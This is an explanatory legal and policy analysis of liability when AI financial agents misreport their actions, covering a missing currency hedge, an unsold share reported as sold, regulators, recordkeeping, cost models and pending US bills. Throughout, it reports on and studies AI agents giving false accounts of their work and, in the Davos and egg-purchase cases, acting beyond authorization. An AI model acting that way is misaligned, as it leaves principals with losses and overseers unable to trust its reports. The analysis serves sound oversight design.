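Most of the foreign guidance concerns agents that deal with customers. ESMA's statement covers AI in investment services for the public, and the HKMA's 2024 circular is about protecting bank customers from generative AI. The Securities and Futures Commission, not the HKMA, would regulate a Hong Kong fund manager. Its November 2024 circular requires a person to check AI-generated investment advice for factual accuracy before a client receives it. The treasury agent's message went to the firm's own manager, so that requirement would not have applied.

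Singapore's draft comes closer to the hedge case, because it covers AI across a financial firm's business and expressly includes agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. A treasury agent whose reports nobody checks would score high on reliance, and MAS would expect the firm to control it more tightly. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS considers a firm's compliance with them when it assesses the firm's risk.

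The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, keeps financial firms fully responsible for work they outsource, but it also lets EU authorities oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies. It included FIS, which is building the anti-money-laundering agent on Claude, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. This oversight mainly concerns outages, security and similar risks, so it would not normally cover a single case of an agent misinforming a customer.

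American bank regulators can also examine companies that perform certain services for banks. The SEC and FINRA have no comparable general power over a fund manager's software supplier.

### When the agent misinforms its supervisor

Holding a firm responsible for its tools makes clear that the firm must answer to the regulator. A fund manager, for example, cannot avoid questions about its supervision by proving that its agent deceived it. But this approach is less effective at preventing false reports, because the person supervising an agent often depends on it for information about what it did.

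Human review helps only if the reviewer sees something the agent did not write, such as the bank's reply. If a manager approves a summary in which the agent wrongly says "hedge in place", a person has reviewed it but had no way to notice the error.

Checking a sample has a similar limit. Suppose the treasury agent sends 400 reports a year, one of them is false, and a supervisor compares 20 randomly chosen reports with the banks' messages. The supervisor has a 5 percent chance of checking the false one. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how often an agent misreports, but a firm that needs to catch one expensive error has to compare every report.

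The kind of log also matters, because the rejection appears only in a log of the agent's actions and the replies it received. A log of outputs contains the sentence "the hedge is in place", which is good evidence of what the agent told the manager but tells a supervisor nothing new. FINRA suggests keeping output logs for generative AI and tracking actions for agents.

The risk grows when an agent does the supervising. Ruppert lists surveillance agents among those that brokerages are exploring. Suppose such an agent reports that it reviewed 500 trading alerts and found nothing suspicious, when it opened only 300. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often overstated file reviews in this way. The brokerage's supervision records would then show a complete review that never took place. FINRA advises firms that use generative AI for supervision to consider the model's reliability and accuracy,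 but that advice does not include a way to check whether a review was completed. The simplest check is to have ordinary software count the alerts the agent opened.

Financial firms solved a similar problem with people by separating the job of trading from the job of confirming trades. Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings, controlled both in the bank's Singapore office, which let him hide losses of 827 million pounds. The losses destroyed the bank in 1995. The treasury agent also did both jobs, since it submitted the order and recorded the result. Separating the jobs would protect the fund whether the agent was deceptive or confused. A second AI agent would be a weak check if it only read the first one's report.

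The duty to supervise can also hurt the deployer in a lawsuit. Brokers' customers generally cannot sue for a breach of FINRA's rules alone, but courts and arbitrators may treat such rules as evidence of reasonable conduct. If the fund sued the operator for negligence, the operator, which may have no financial regulator itself, could likewise point to the manager's duties under the Advisers Act and argue that a regulated firm should have checked.

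### Which records would have exposed the missing hedge?

Suppose the manager is an American adviser registered with the SEC, and the hedge is an ordinary currency forward. SEC Rule 204-2 lists the records the adviser must keep, but much of the list concerns securities, so it fits the hedge poorly.

| Record | Would it have exposed the false report? | Must the manager keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of the order | No, it describes the order and not the bank's answer | Only for securities |
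| The bank's rejection message | Yes | Clearly for a securities order, doubtful for a currency forward |
| The agent's report to the manager | Not alone, but it proves what the manager was told | Doubtful |
| Trade confirmations | Yes, because there would be none for this hedge | Yes, for completed transactions, if the manager has custody of the fund's assets |
| The fund's ledger | Only if someone compared it with the bank's records | Yes, if the manager has custody |
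| The agent's log of actions and replies | Yes | No express requirement |

The rule is therefore least clear about the two records that prove the error most directly, the rejection and the action log. For brokers, Rule 17a-4 covers communications about their business generally, so it would probably require a broker to keep both the bank's message and the agent's report. Daly has called the advisers' rule outdated because it was written with paper letters in mind, and he wants any new version to be technology-neutral. A neutral rule could still require advisers to keep the other side's reply to every order, whether or not the order involved a security.

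A private fund manager usually has custody in the legal sense, so it must keep confirmations of the fund's transactions. These are the most useful of its required records because a trade that appears in the ledger but never happened will have no confirmation. The missing confirmation doesn't break any recordkeeping rule, so someone has to notice that, for example, a hedge in the ledger has no matching confirmation.

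European rules would be more likely to force that comparison. In the EU and Britain, both sides of a currency forward generally have to report it to a trade repository, a central database of derivatives, by the end of the next working day. If the manager reported the hedge from its agent's ledger, the repository would find no matching report from the bank, which could reveal the error within days. This check wouldn't work if the manager had delegated its reporting to the bank, as many funds do, because the bank would have no trade to report for either side.

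EU rules also make financial firms compare their lists of open derivatives with each counterparty. A firm with no more than 50 contracts with a bank has to do this only once a quarter, so it could comply and still incur the whole loss in the hedge case before the next comparison. If the currency typically moves 0.5 percent in a day and each day's move is independent of the last, a typical move over $d$ trading days is $0.5\sqrt{d}$ percent. On a 50 million dollar position, that is 250,000 dollars over one day, about 1.1 million over a month of 21 trading days, and about 2 million over a quarter of 63.

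The manager can exceed these requirements at little cost. It can ask the bank to send every confirmation and rejection to an address that the agent cannot read or edit, and have ordinary software compare those messages with the ledger each day. It should also get a contractual right to the operator's action logs, because the SEC can demand records from the manager, which can hand over only what it has or can obtain.

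## Who answers when a retail investor's own trading agent misreports?

A retail investor with a trading agent is in much the same position as the fund manager, but has less money at stake, no compliance staff and no chance to negotiate the terms. The agent usually trades through a broker, which owes customers duties that software suppliers do not. But those duties mostly concern orders and advice, so an investor whose agent falsely reports a sale will probably bear the loss.

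### How the products work

Robinhood, an American brokerage with about 29 million customers, opened its platform to outside AI agents on May 27, 2026. A customer connects an agent such as ChatGPT or Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use other companies' services. The agent trades in a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can also read the balances and order history of all the customer's other Robinhood accounts. The app notifies the customer of every trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent at any time, according to Robinhood's launch announcement (2026).

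In September the company announced a second product, Robinhood Agents, which runs inside its own app. The customer names the agent and picks a model from OpenAI or another developer (Robinhood, 2026). This makes Robinhood the operator. When a customer connects ChatGPT instead, OpenAI is both developer and operator.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a similar service for outside agents on June 11, according to The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots* (2026). The table compares the three products.

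| | Robinhood Agentic Trading | Robinhood Agents | Coinbase for Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the agent? | An outside company the customer chooses | Robinhood, with a model the customer chooses | An outside company the customer chooses |
| What money can it use? | A separate account | A separate account | A separate portfolio or the main account |
| Does the customer approve each trade? | Optional, and not yet available to everyone in November | Yes, unless the customer turns this off | Depends on the agent; Coinbase promised limits on trade size and spending "soon" |

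By late September, customers had opened more than 150,000 agent accounts at Robinhood, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is roughly 200 uses per account a day, including price checks as well as trades.

Robinhood's disclosures for outside agents put the risk on the customer. The company says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents", does not guarantee their output, and is not responsible for losses from their decisions. Customers must review their accounts and make sure the agent is working as intended. Finder, a comparison site, reports that Robinhood also disclaims control and supervision of the agents in its own app.

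### The share that was never sold

Suppose a woman holds 500 shares in her agent account and tells the agent to sell them if the price falls to 40 dollars. When it does, the agent places an order to sell at 40 dollars or more. The price drops to 39 before anyone buys, so the order stays open. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool for placing an order and another for checking its status. The agent doesn't check the status and tells her, "Sold 500 shares at 40 dollars."

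Two weeks later the shares are worth 30 dollars. If she had known the truth on the first day, she could have sold at 39, so the false report cost her 4,500 dollars.

Requiring her to approve each trade would not have helped. She wanted the order and would have approved it, and the mistake came afterward, as it did with the missing hedge.

### What the broker owes her

Under the SEC's Rule 10b-10, a broker must send a customer written confirmation of each securities trade, including the price and the number of shares. This is a good check on an agent that secretly buys something, because the customer receives a confirmation she did not expect. It is much weaker when the agent reports a sale that never happened, because she has to notice that no confirmation arrived. Her account activity would show the open order, and her next statement would show that she still owned the shares, but statements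 may come only once a quarter.

The broker probably breached no duty in handling the order. It had to seek the best reasonably available price, but it could not sell below the limit the agent had set. If its system had wrongly reported to the agent that the order was filled, the investor would have a good argument that the broker caused the loss.

Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a securities transaction, an investment strategy or a type of account. They must disclose conflicts of interest, take reasonable care over the recommendation and have policies for managing conflicts. The rule applies only to recommendations, which the SEC does not rigidly define. It considers whether a communication is a "call to action" that would reasonably influence someone to trade. The more closely a message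 is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

If an outside agent advises a retail investor to sell, it is hard to treat that advice as her broker's recommendation. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that Robinhood compares agents' suggestions to advice from the internet or a friend. The comparison is reasonable for an agent she brings herself, but much less convincing for one in Robinhood's app, because that agent can read her portfolio and place the trade it suggests.

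Robinhood's *RHF Use and Risk Disclosures* treats every order as the decision of the customer or the customer's authorized agent, unless the broker has clearly labeled a communication as an individualized recommendation. But whether a broker made a recommendation depends on the facts, so its label does not settle the question. In a comment letter, Robinhood (2023) urged state securities regulators to withdraw a proposal that it said would improperly redefine "recommendation".

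Even a broad definition of "recommendation" would not help much with the unsold shares, because "I sold your shares" is a report of a completed trade, not a recommendation. The regulation would fit better if the agent had recommended an unsuitable share. It also gives customers no right to sue for damages.

If the woman had used the agent in Robinhood's app, she would have a better claim for negligent misrepresentation, because Robinhood would have shown her a false statement about an order that its own records listed as still open. It could easily have compared the two. FINRA's rules also prohibit brokers from making false or misleading statements to customers, whether a person or a program writes them.

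Robinhood would rely on its disclaimers. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act or the SEC's rules under it, so a customer cannot waive her right to receive trade confirmations or the protection of Regulation Best Interest. The section does not void a waiver of an ordinary negligence claim. Whether such a waiver is enforceable depends on state law.

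### Is the developer an investment adviser?

Under the Investment Advisers Act, an investment adviser is anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Advisers must generally register with the SEC or a state, and they owe clients fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. A developer charges for a model that may recommend shares, but the developer could argue that it sells a general-purpose tool and is not in the business of giving advice.

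It might also invoke the Act's exclusion for publishers of genuine financial publications with "general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the SEC tried to stop Christopher Lowe from publishing investment newsletters after revoking his firm's registration because of his criminal convictions. The Supreme Court held that the exclusion covered the newsletters because they offered impersonal commentary to anyone who subscribed, and Lowe did not tailor them to a particular reader's portfolio.

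Unlike Lowe's newsletters, a trading agent writes for one customer, can take her holdings into account and acts on the result. In a separate opinion, Justice Byron White distinguished publishers from an adviser who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand". That description fits an agent told to build and manage a portfolio, but it fits less well if the agent only carries out the customer's decision about what to sell and when, as in the example.

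The SEC has treated automatic trading as a reason to deny the exclusion. In 2006 it settled a case against Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher whose subscribers could have brokers carry out its recommendations automatically. It found that Weiss had acted as an unregistered adviser. A developer could argue that Weiss chose the trades, whereas an AI model responds to each user's instructions. No court has decided whether that difference is enough for the exclusion to apply.

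A broker has a separate exclusion if its advice is "solely incidental" to its brokerage business and it receives no special compensation for the advice. Robinhood's in-app agents could make both conditions harder to meet. Roberts reports that the company plans to charge customers for the computing their agents use, and customers might argue that this charge is payment for advice. The SEC has said that a broker with unlimited discretion over an account provides more than incidental advice, and Robinhood has announced "Loops", standing instructions that would let an agent trade around the clock.

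A company can offer an AI product through a registered adviser. Coinbase offers an in-app AI adviser through an SEC-registered subsidiary, alongside its service for outside agents. Robinhood uses a registered adviser for its own portfolio-management service. A customer may therefore get different legal protection from two AI products from the same company.

Registration would still not get the woman her 4,500 dollars back under federal law, because the Advisers Act gives her no claim for damages, just as it gives the fund's investors none. At most, she might recover her fees from a developer that should have registered and did not. A year's fees would be 240 dollars at 20 dollars a month.

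### What the developer's terms leave

She could recover little more under the developer's consumer terms. OpenAI's 2025 terms capped its liability at the greater of 100 dollars or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. On the same subscription, the cap is again 240 dollars, about 5 percent of her loss. Anthropic's terms counted only the previous six months, which would lower the cap to 120 dollars. Like the companies' business contracts, both sets of terms disclaimed any guarantee that the output was accurate.

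Anthropic's terms went further and prohibited consumers from relying on the service to buy or sell securities. That clause is hard to reconcile with a product that lets customers connect Claude to a brokerage account. A customer could argue that a company cannot fairly promote its model for trading and also forbid people to rely on it for that purpose. The argument would be weaker if only the broker had promoted that use.

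Consumers have some protections that businesses lack. Many states let them sue over deceptive trade practices without proving intent, and courts are more willing to find a harsh contract term unconscionable. An investor would still have to show that a misleading advertisement or an unfair term contributed to her loss.

British law would give her a better chance. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business must perform a service with reasonable care, and an unfair term does not bind a consumer. A court could therefore disregard the cap, but she would still need to prove that the developer was careless.

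### The lawmakers' letter to the SEC

On June 23, 2026, Representatives Bill Foster, Brad Sherman and six other Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC Chairman Atkins to ask who is responsible when retail customers trade through AI agents. They attached 13 questions to the letter (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026).

The lawmakers asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, including its duties to supervise, keep records and comply with Regulation Best Interest. They also asked what liability developers face, when a developer or its agent must register as a broker or adviser, and whether agents, or the companies controlling them, must act in the customer's best interest and disclose conflicts.

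The lawmakers wrote that brokers' disclaimers about not supervising or auditing agents "create uncertainty regarding legal responsibility", but they did not argue that the disclaimers were invalid. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) says the lawmakers were concerned that platforms could avoid normal investor protections by calling agents third-party tools.

None of the questions directly concerns an agent that misreports its own trades. The closest ones are about agents acting on made-up information, and whether the SEC has required or recommended transaction logs and procedures for customer disputes. Both measures would help the woman with the unsold shares. Robinhood says its support staff can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did, which could help prove that the agent's report was false. But the company has not promised to compensate customers when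 the agent's actions differ from the request.

The lawmakers also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, which the agency withdrew in June 2025. It would have required firms to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest that put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. An honest error about a completed sale would not have been such a conflict.

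The lawmakers asked for a reply by July 31, but the SEC does not appear to have published one. Its examination priorities and its officials' speeches since then do not settle whether a broker is responsible for an outside agent that its customer uses. Atkins's remark that firms are responsible for the tools they "deploy" suggests that Robinhood is responsible for the agent in its own app but may not be for an outside agent, which the customer deploys.

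### Has the customer accepted the risk?

Brokers can reasonably argue that customers accept the risk of using an outside agent. The customer chooses the agent, decides how much money to give it and receives a plain warning that it can make mistakes. The broker may see only the agent's orders, not what it tells the customer. If brokers had to compensate customers for every false report, they might stop admitting outside agents, or admit only a few they had tested.

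Critics can answer that the disclaimers together leave the customer with nobody to hold responsible. The broker disclaims responsibility for the agent, the developer disclaims the accuracy of its output and caps what it will pay, and the agent cannot be sued. The customer also received the warning before she had any reason to doubt a particular report, and the report made her less likely to check.

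The brokers' argument is stronger for bad trades than for false reports. An investor who asks an agent to pick shares knows they may fall, but she has less reason to expect the agent to report a sale that never happened, even if the disclosures mention errors. Acceptance of risk is also a poor defense for the broker when the agent is part of its app, because the broker supplies the agent and has the record that would show the report was false.

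A disclaimer would not normally protect a company that knew its agent reported sales that never happened and still advertised it as reliable, so the critics overstate their case if they mean that nobody could ever be liable. For most customers, the larger obstacle may be the cost of a lawyer. Finder reports about 200,000 agent accounts at Robinhood. If 1 percent of those customers, or 2,000 people, each lost $4,500 to a false report, their combined loss would be $9 million, but few of them would find it worthwhile to hire a lawyer.

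## Where should the loss fall, and what would pending bills change?

No single rule puts the loss on the right party for every task, because the easiest way to prevent a false report varies. A fund manager can look up a trade confirmation in minutes, but checking an agent's summary of 300 contracts may require reading them. Members of Congress have proposed several bills on AI liability, most meant for people outside the chain of developer, operator and deployer. None would clearly give a company like the fund a right to recover its $2 million.

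### What prevention costs

Suppose 1,000 deployers each get 1,000 reports a year from agents built on the same model. One report in 1,000 is false and costs its deployer $20,000, so the deployers together lose $20 million a year. A deployer can check reports by hand for $8 each, which catches 80 percent of the false ones in time. The developer can spend $5 million a year on a fix that halves the number of false reports.

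If the deployers check everything, they spend 8 million dollars and still miss 200 false reports, which cost another 4 million. If the developer makes the fix and nobody checks, the fix costs 5 million and the remaining 500 false reports cost 10 million. The table gives the total yearly cost, and its last column assumes each check takes longer and costs 12 dollars.

| Precautions | Total with checks at 8 dollars | Total with checks at 12 dollars |
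|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million dollars | 20 million dollars |
| Checks only | 12 million dollars | 16 million dollars |
| Fix only | 15 million dollars | 15 million dollars |
| Both | 15 million dollars | 19 million dollars |

If each check costs 8 dollars, checking alone is cheapest, and adding the fix would cost 5 million dollars to prevent 2 million in losses. At 11 dollars, checking alone and the fix alone cost the same, and at 12 the fix alone is cheapest. So a few minutes' difference in how long a check takes can change who ought to prevent the error.

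### Leaving the loss with the deployer

A deployer that bears its own losses expects to lose 20,000 dollars a year. Checks at 8 dollars each would reduce its total cost to 12,000 dollars. At 12 dollars each, the total would be 16,000 dollars, so it would still check. The 5 million dollar fix would cost less, at 15,000 dollars per deployer, but no deployer can buy it alone.

The developer could make the fix and charge more if customers could tell that the model had improved. But a deployer that receives 1,000 reports a year would see an average of one false report a year before the fix and one every two years afterward, a drop that is hard to distinguish from luck. Public tests of how often each model misreports would help customers see the improvement.

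The best argument for this rule is that the deployer usually knows the stakes. The manager knows whether a hedge covers $50 million or $50,000 and can take more care over the larger one, but the developer has no way to tell. The rule works badly when checking the agent's report means redoing the task, or when one false report could ruin the deployer. Existing contracts come close to this rule because their liability caps leave most of a large loss with the customer.

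### Strict liability for the developer

If the developer had to compensate every deployer in full, it would make the fix, because it would face 20 million dollars in claims without it and a total of 15 million with it. But deployers would no longer have a financial reason to check. The total would therefore be 15 million dollars whatever a check costs. That is the lowest possible total if a check costs 12 dollars, but 3 million more than necessary if a check costs 8. A legislature could keep deployers careful by reducing compensation for anyone who skipped an easy check.

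The developer would also pay only for false reports that deployers discover and pursue. If half of deployers did so, the developer would expect 10 million dollars of claims. The fix would save it 5 million dollars, the same amount the fix costs, so the developer would have little reason to make it.

Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), an essay Factkeepers republished from The Conversation, argues that this rule would shift risk from society to companies seeking vast revenues. That argument is strongest when an agent harms strangers, who never chose it and gain nothing from it.

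Deployers are the developer's customers, so the developer would try to recover its costs by charging them more, on average 15,000 dollars each in the example. A small firm whose errors rarely cost more than 500 dollars would be paying to protect much larger firms.

### Dividing the loss by fault

Courts that knew all these figures could reach the cheapest result at either price. At 8 dollars a check, they would blame a deployer that didn't check and excuse the developer for omitting a fix that would add little. At 12 dollars, they would excuse the deployer and blame the developer.

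A court usually examines one party's conduct after one loss. At 8 dollars a check, each precaution looks worthwhile on its own, because the fix prevents 10 million dollars of losses for 5 million and the checks prevent 16 million for 8 million. A court that considered each precaution separately would call both parties careless. If they then took both precautions, the total cost would be 15 million dollars instead of 12 million. At 12 dollars a check, taking both would raise the total from 15 million to 19 million.

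Proving fault is also expensive. A deployer that lost $20,000 could easily spend more than that on an expert to interpret the agent's logs, although the fund would probably find the expense worthwhile with $2 million at stake.

*Acting with AI* proposes using those logs to distinguish tasks in which a person controls each step, tasks that the person and agent plan together, and "autonomous drift", in which the agent leaves the authorized task without asking. In one of its cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not afford it and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Under the paper's approach, the question would be whether Heyneman had accepted sponsorship as part of the plan or the agent had chosen it without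 asking him.

The category that applies can change during a single event. When the manager orders the hedge, a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps. When the manager copies "in place" into the investor letter, a person is acting on the agent's information, which the paper compares to relying on a professional. A court could reasonably divide the two losses differently, because the manager had little chance to intervene while the agent was placing the order but could have checked before sending the letter.

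### Making the operator pay first

The operator could also compensate the deployer first and then recover from the developer whatever part of the loss the model caused. American law already does something similar for cars. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), a brake defect caused a driver to crash his new Ford. California's Supreme Court held both Ford and the dealer strictly liable. It reasoned that the dealer may be the only company an injured buyer can easily reach, and that the dealer can press the manufacturer for safer cars and settle the cost with it afterward.

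An operator can often do more than a car dealer, because it can automate the check. Suppose ten operators serve 100 deployers each, and each operator spends 300,000 dollars a year on software that compares reports with outside records and catches 90 percent of the false ones. The software costs 3 million dollars in total and the remaining 100 false reports cost 2 million, so the combined cost is 5 million, less than half the cost of checking by hand. An operator facing 2 million dollars of claims a year would have good reason to buy the software.

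This works only if there is a record to compare with the agent's report, such as a bank's reply or a count of opened files. No such record shows whether the agent understood a contract, so for that task a better model may matter more than anything the operator builds.

The operator is also well placed to settle the rest with the developer, because it could check its logs to see whether the model or its own software was at fault. But developers usually supply their models "as is", so this rule needs new contract terms or new law.

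Its other weakness is that the operator may not be able to pay. An operator with 100 customers, each paying 120,000 dollars a year, earns 12 million a year and could probably survive one missed hedge. If a model update made the operator's agents misreport a hedge of that size for every customer in the same week, the operator would owe 200 million. The developer would have caused the problem and probably has more money, but if the operator went bankrupt, customers would still need a way to recover their losses from the developer. Future of Life Institute (2026) offers one in a model state bill that would authorize joint liability along the chain of parties behind a harmful model.

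Making the operator pay first seems the best of the four rules for reports on the agent's own actions, as long as a deployer that skips an obvious check on a large trade loses part of its compensation. The case for this rule is weaker for general research, where the operator may be no better able to detect an error than its customer.

Losses too small to sue over may need a different approach. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with immunity in exchange for safeguards, and with no-fault compensation schemes. Haykel recounts how OpenAI's Operator agent spent 31.43 dollars of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. No lawyer would take that case, but a compensation scheme could pay the claim quickly. In the cost example, a scheme would need 20 dollars per report to cover every loss. If every company paid the same rate, none would gain by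 preventing errors, so the charge would have to rise with a model's or operator's error rate.

### The bills before Congress

The table lists the main proposals as of early December 2026. Congress has passed none of them.

| Proposal | Status | Would it help the fund recover its loss? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025 | It covers financial injury, but the fund probably could not sue under it |
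| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Probably not, because it is meant for third parties |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft, outlined in November 2026 | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Announced September 2026 | No, it concerns hacking |
| AI AGENT Act | Introduced July 2026 | No, it creates duties but does not allocate losses |
| RISE Act | Introduced June 2025 | No, it would protect the developer |

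The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Richard Durbin, the lead sponsor of the AI LEAD Act, and Cynthia Lummis, the lead sponsor of the RISE Act, did not seek re-election to the Senate, so other members would have to reintroduce those bills.

### The AI LEAD Act

Of the six proposals, the AI LEAD Act would change the most for a deceived deployer. Durbin, a Democrat, wrote it with the Republican Josh Hawley. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists Peter Welch and Angus King among the bill's other supporters.

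The U.S. Senate bill defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury", so the economic loss rule would not block claims under the bill. A claimant would not need a contract with a developer to hold the developer strictly liable. The bill defines a "developer" as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, which would include both the company that trained the model and the operator that built the treasury agent.

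For design defects, the bill largely follows the Restatement. A claimant would normally have to propose a reasonable alternative design, and a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident. A claimant would not need an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", but Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not expressly define that term. Strict liability requires the product to be "unreasonably dangerous", and a court might doubt that this describes software that can cause only financial loss.

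Section 201 would make a contract term unenforceable if it "unreasonably" limits a developer's liability to a deployer. The fund is a deployer under the bill because it uses the agent for its own business. Some caps would remain enforceable, but a cap in standard terms that covers 6 percent of a foreseeable loss looks vulnerable.

The fund may be unable to sue under section 301, which allows suits by the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general, and "an individual", an individual's legal representative or a class of individuals. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" in another statute meant a human being and not an organization. The bill's definition of "person" lists individuals and corporations separately, which suggests that "individual" has the same meaning in the bill.

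The bill's sponsors may well have meant to let companies sue too. The bill defines a claimant as "any person", its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and a Senate Judiciary Committee summary describes it as letting "private actors" sue. But a court would probably follow the narrower word in section 301, "individual". Replacing it with "person" would solve the problem.

As written, the bill would let the woman whose agent never sold her shares sue for her 4,500 dollars and ask for her legal fees. The fund probably could not sue under the bill, but it might still use section 201 in an ordinary contract case, because that section also covers limits on liability under state law. The fund would first have to prove a breach, but defeating the cap could then add up to 1.88 million dollars to its recovery.

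If an individual investor sued both the manager and the developer under the bill, the court would have to dismiss the manager as long as the developer was in the case and able to pay, unless the manager had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the manager might have to pay in the developer's place and then seek reimbursement. These rules would not protect the manager from a separate securities law claim over its own letter.

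An article in Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, objects that this bill and another by Hawley would make developers and deployers spend more time and money on precautions before releasing their tools. In the cost example, that prediction holds if checks cost 8 dollars but not if they cost 12.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would also move toward product liability. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. The fund could use that duty to argue against the developer, and the fund's investors could use it to argue against the manager.

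### Proposals that protect third parties

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which is strict liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the bill's purpose as making it easier for third parties to sue, while Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* refers more broadly to people harmed by AI systems. The fund would not normally count as a third party, because it hired the agent and told it what to do. An investor who relied on the manager's letter would have a better argument for counting as one.

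Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from companies building the most advanced AI. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also mentions civil penalties, which would not compensate a deployer, and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability as described there would not cover an agent's false report to its own principal.

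Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have a bill on AI hacking. On October 1, Roll Call reported that the bill was still to come, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it. Hawley said that it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would not cover the missing hedge, but if the treasury agent had broken into the bank's computers to force the order through, the bank might have a claim under it, and the manager could be one of the defendants.

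It makes sense to start with third parties, because they had no contract to negotiate and no report to check. Deployers may also benefit if developers make their models more truthful to avoid third-party claims. But developers would have less incentive to prevent false reports that hurt only the deployer, because those reports would not add to the developer's liability.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, which is in the Senate Commerce Committee, comes closest to giving software providers the duties of a human agent. The bill would require an AI agent, and in effect its provider, to follow the user's instructions, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person, and keep auditable records in real time. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the user could not waive these duties, so an operator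 could not remove them in its standard terms.

A provider that let its agent report a rejected order as filled would arguably breach the duty of care, and the records would help prove the report false. But the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill does not say who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization, and gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive one than expected.

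The bill also covers less than its name suggests. It concerns agents that a user authorizes to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf (DLA Piper, 2026). According to *AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, customers may be individuals or businesses, and the uses include online personal finance. A retail investor's agent could therefore qualify if her broker counts as a large platform, but a treasury agent that sends orders directly to a bank probably would not.

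### The RISE Act

Lummis's bill would leave more of the loss with deployers. It would protect a developer from civil claims over AI errors when a professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser, uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical information about the model and its limitations. Her office argued that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals use their tools, according to NBC News. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and the bill would not apply to self-driving cars.

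A fund manager would probably count as a professional. If so, the fund could no longer sue the developer for carelessness over the false hedge report and would have to rely on its claims against the manager and perhaps the operator. Few such claims against developers would succeed today anyway, so the bill would matter more if courts relaxed the economic loss rule.

Lummis's reasoning is sound where a professional can easily check the agent's work, as with a trade confirmation. It is weaker where only the operator or developer has the information that would expose the error, since training in finance does not give a manager access to the agent's logs. In the cost example, the bill would work well if checks cost 8 dollars, but if they cost 12, it would remove the developer's legal incentive to make the fix. Published error rates could restore some of that incentive by letting customers compare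 models.

### The administration's case for existing law

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new AI rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that nothing would ensure safety better than making AI's creators liable for their products. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has argued that existing liability laws would work better than new regulation.

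*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the president also said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On October 9 the administration's Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents and "remedy any and all harm". That wording is broad enough to cover the fund's loss, but the statement gave nobody a right to compensation and did not specify what would happen to a company that ignored it.

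If the right rule depends on the task, judges deciding one case at a time may do better than a statute that treats every agent alike. Ohm told senators that the common law was flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, although he also wanted Congress to add strict liability. States can adjust the law in small steps, as California did with AB 316, which bars the defense that the AI acted autonomously.

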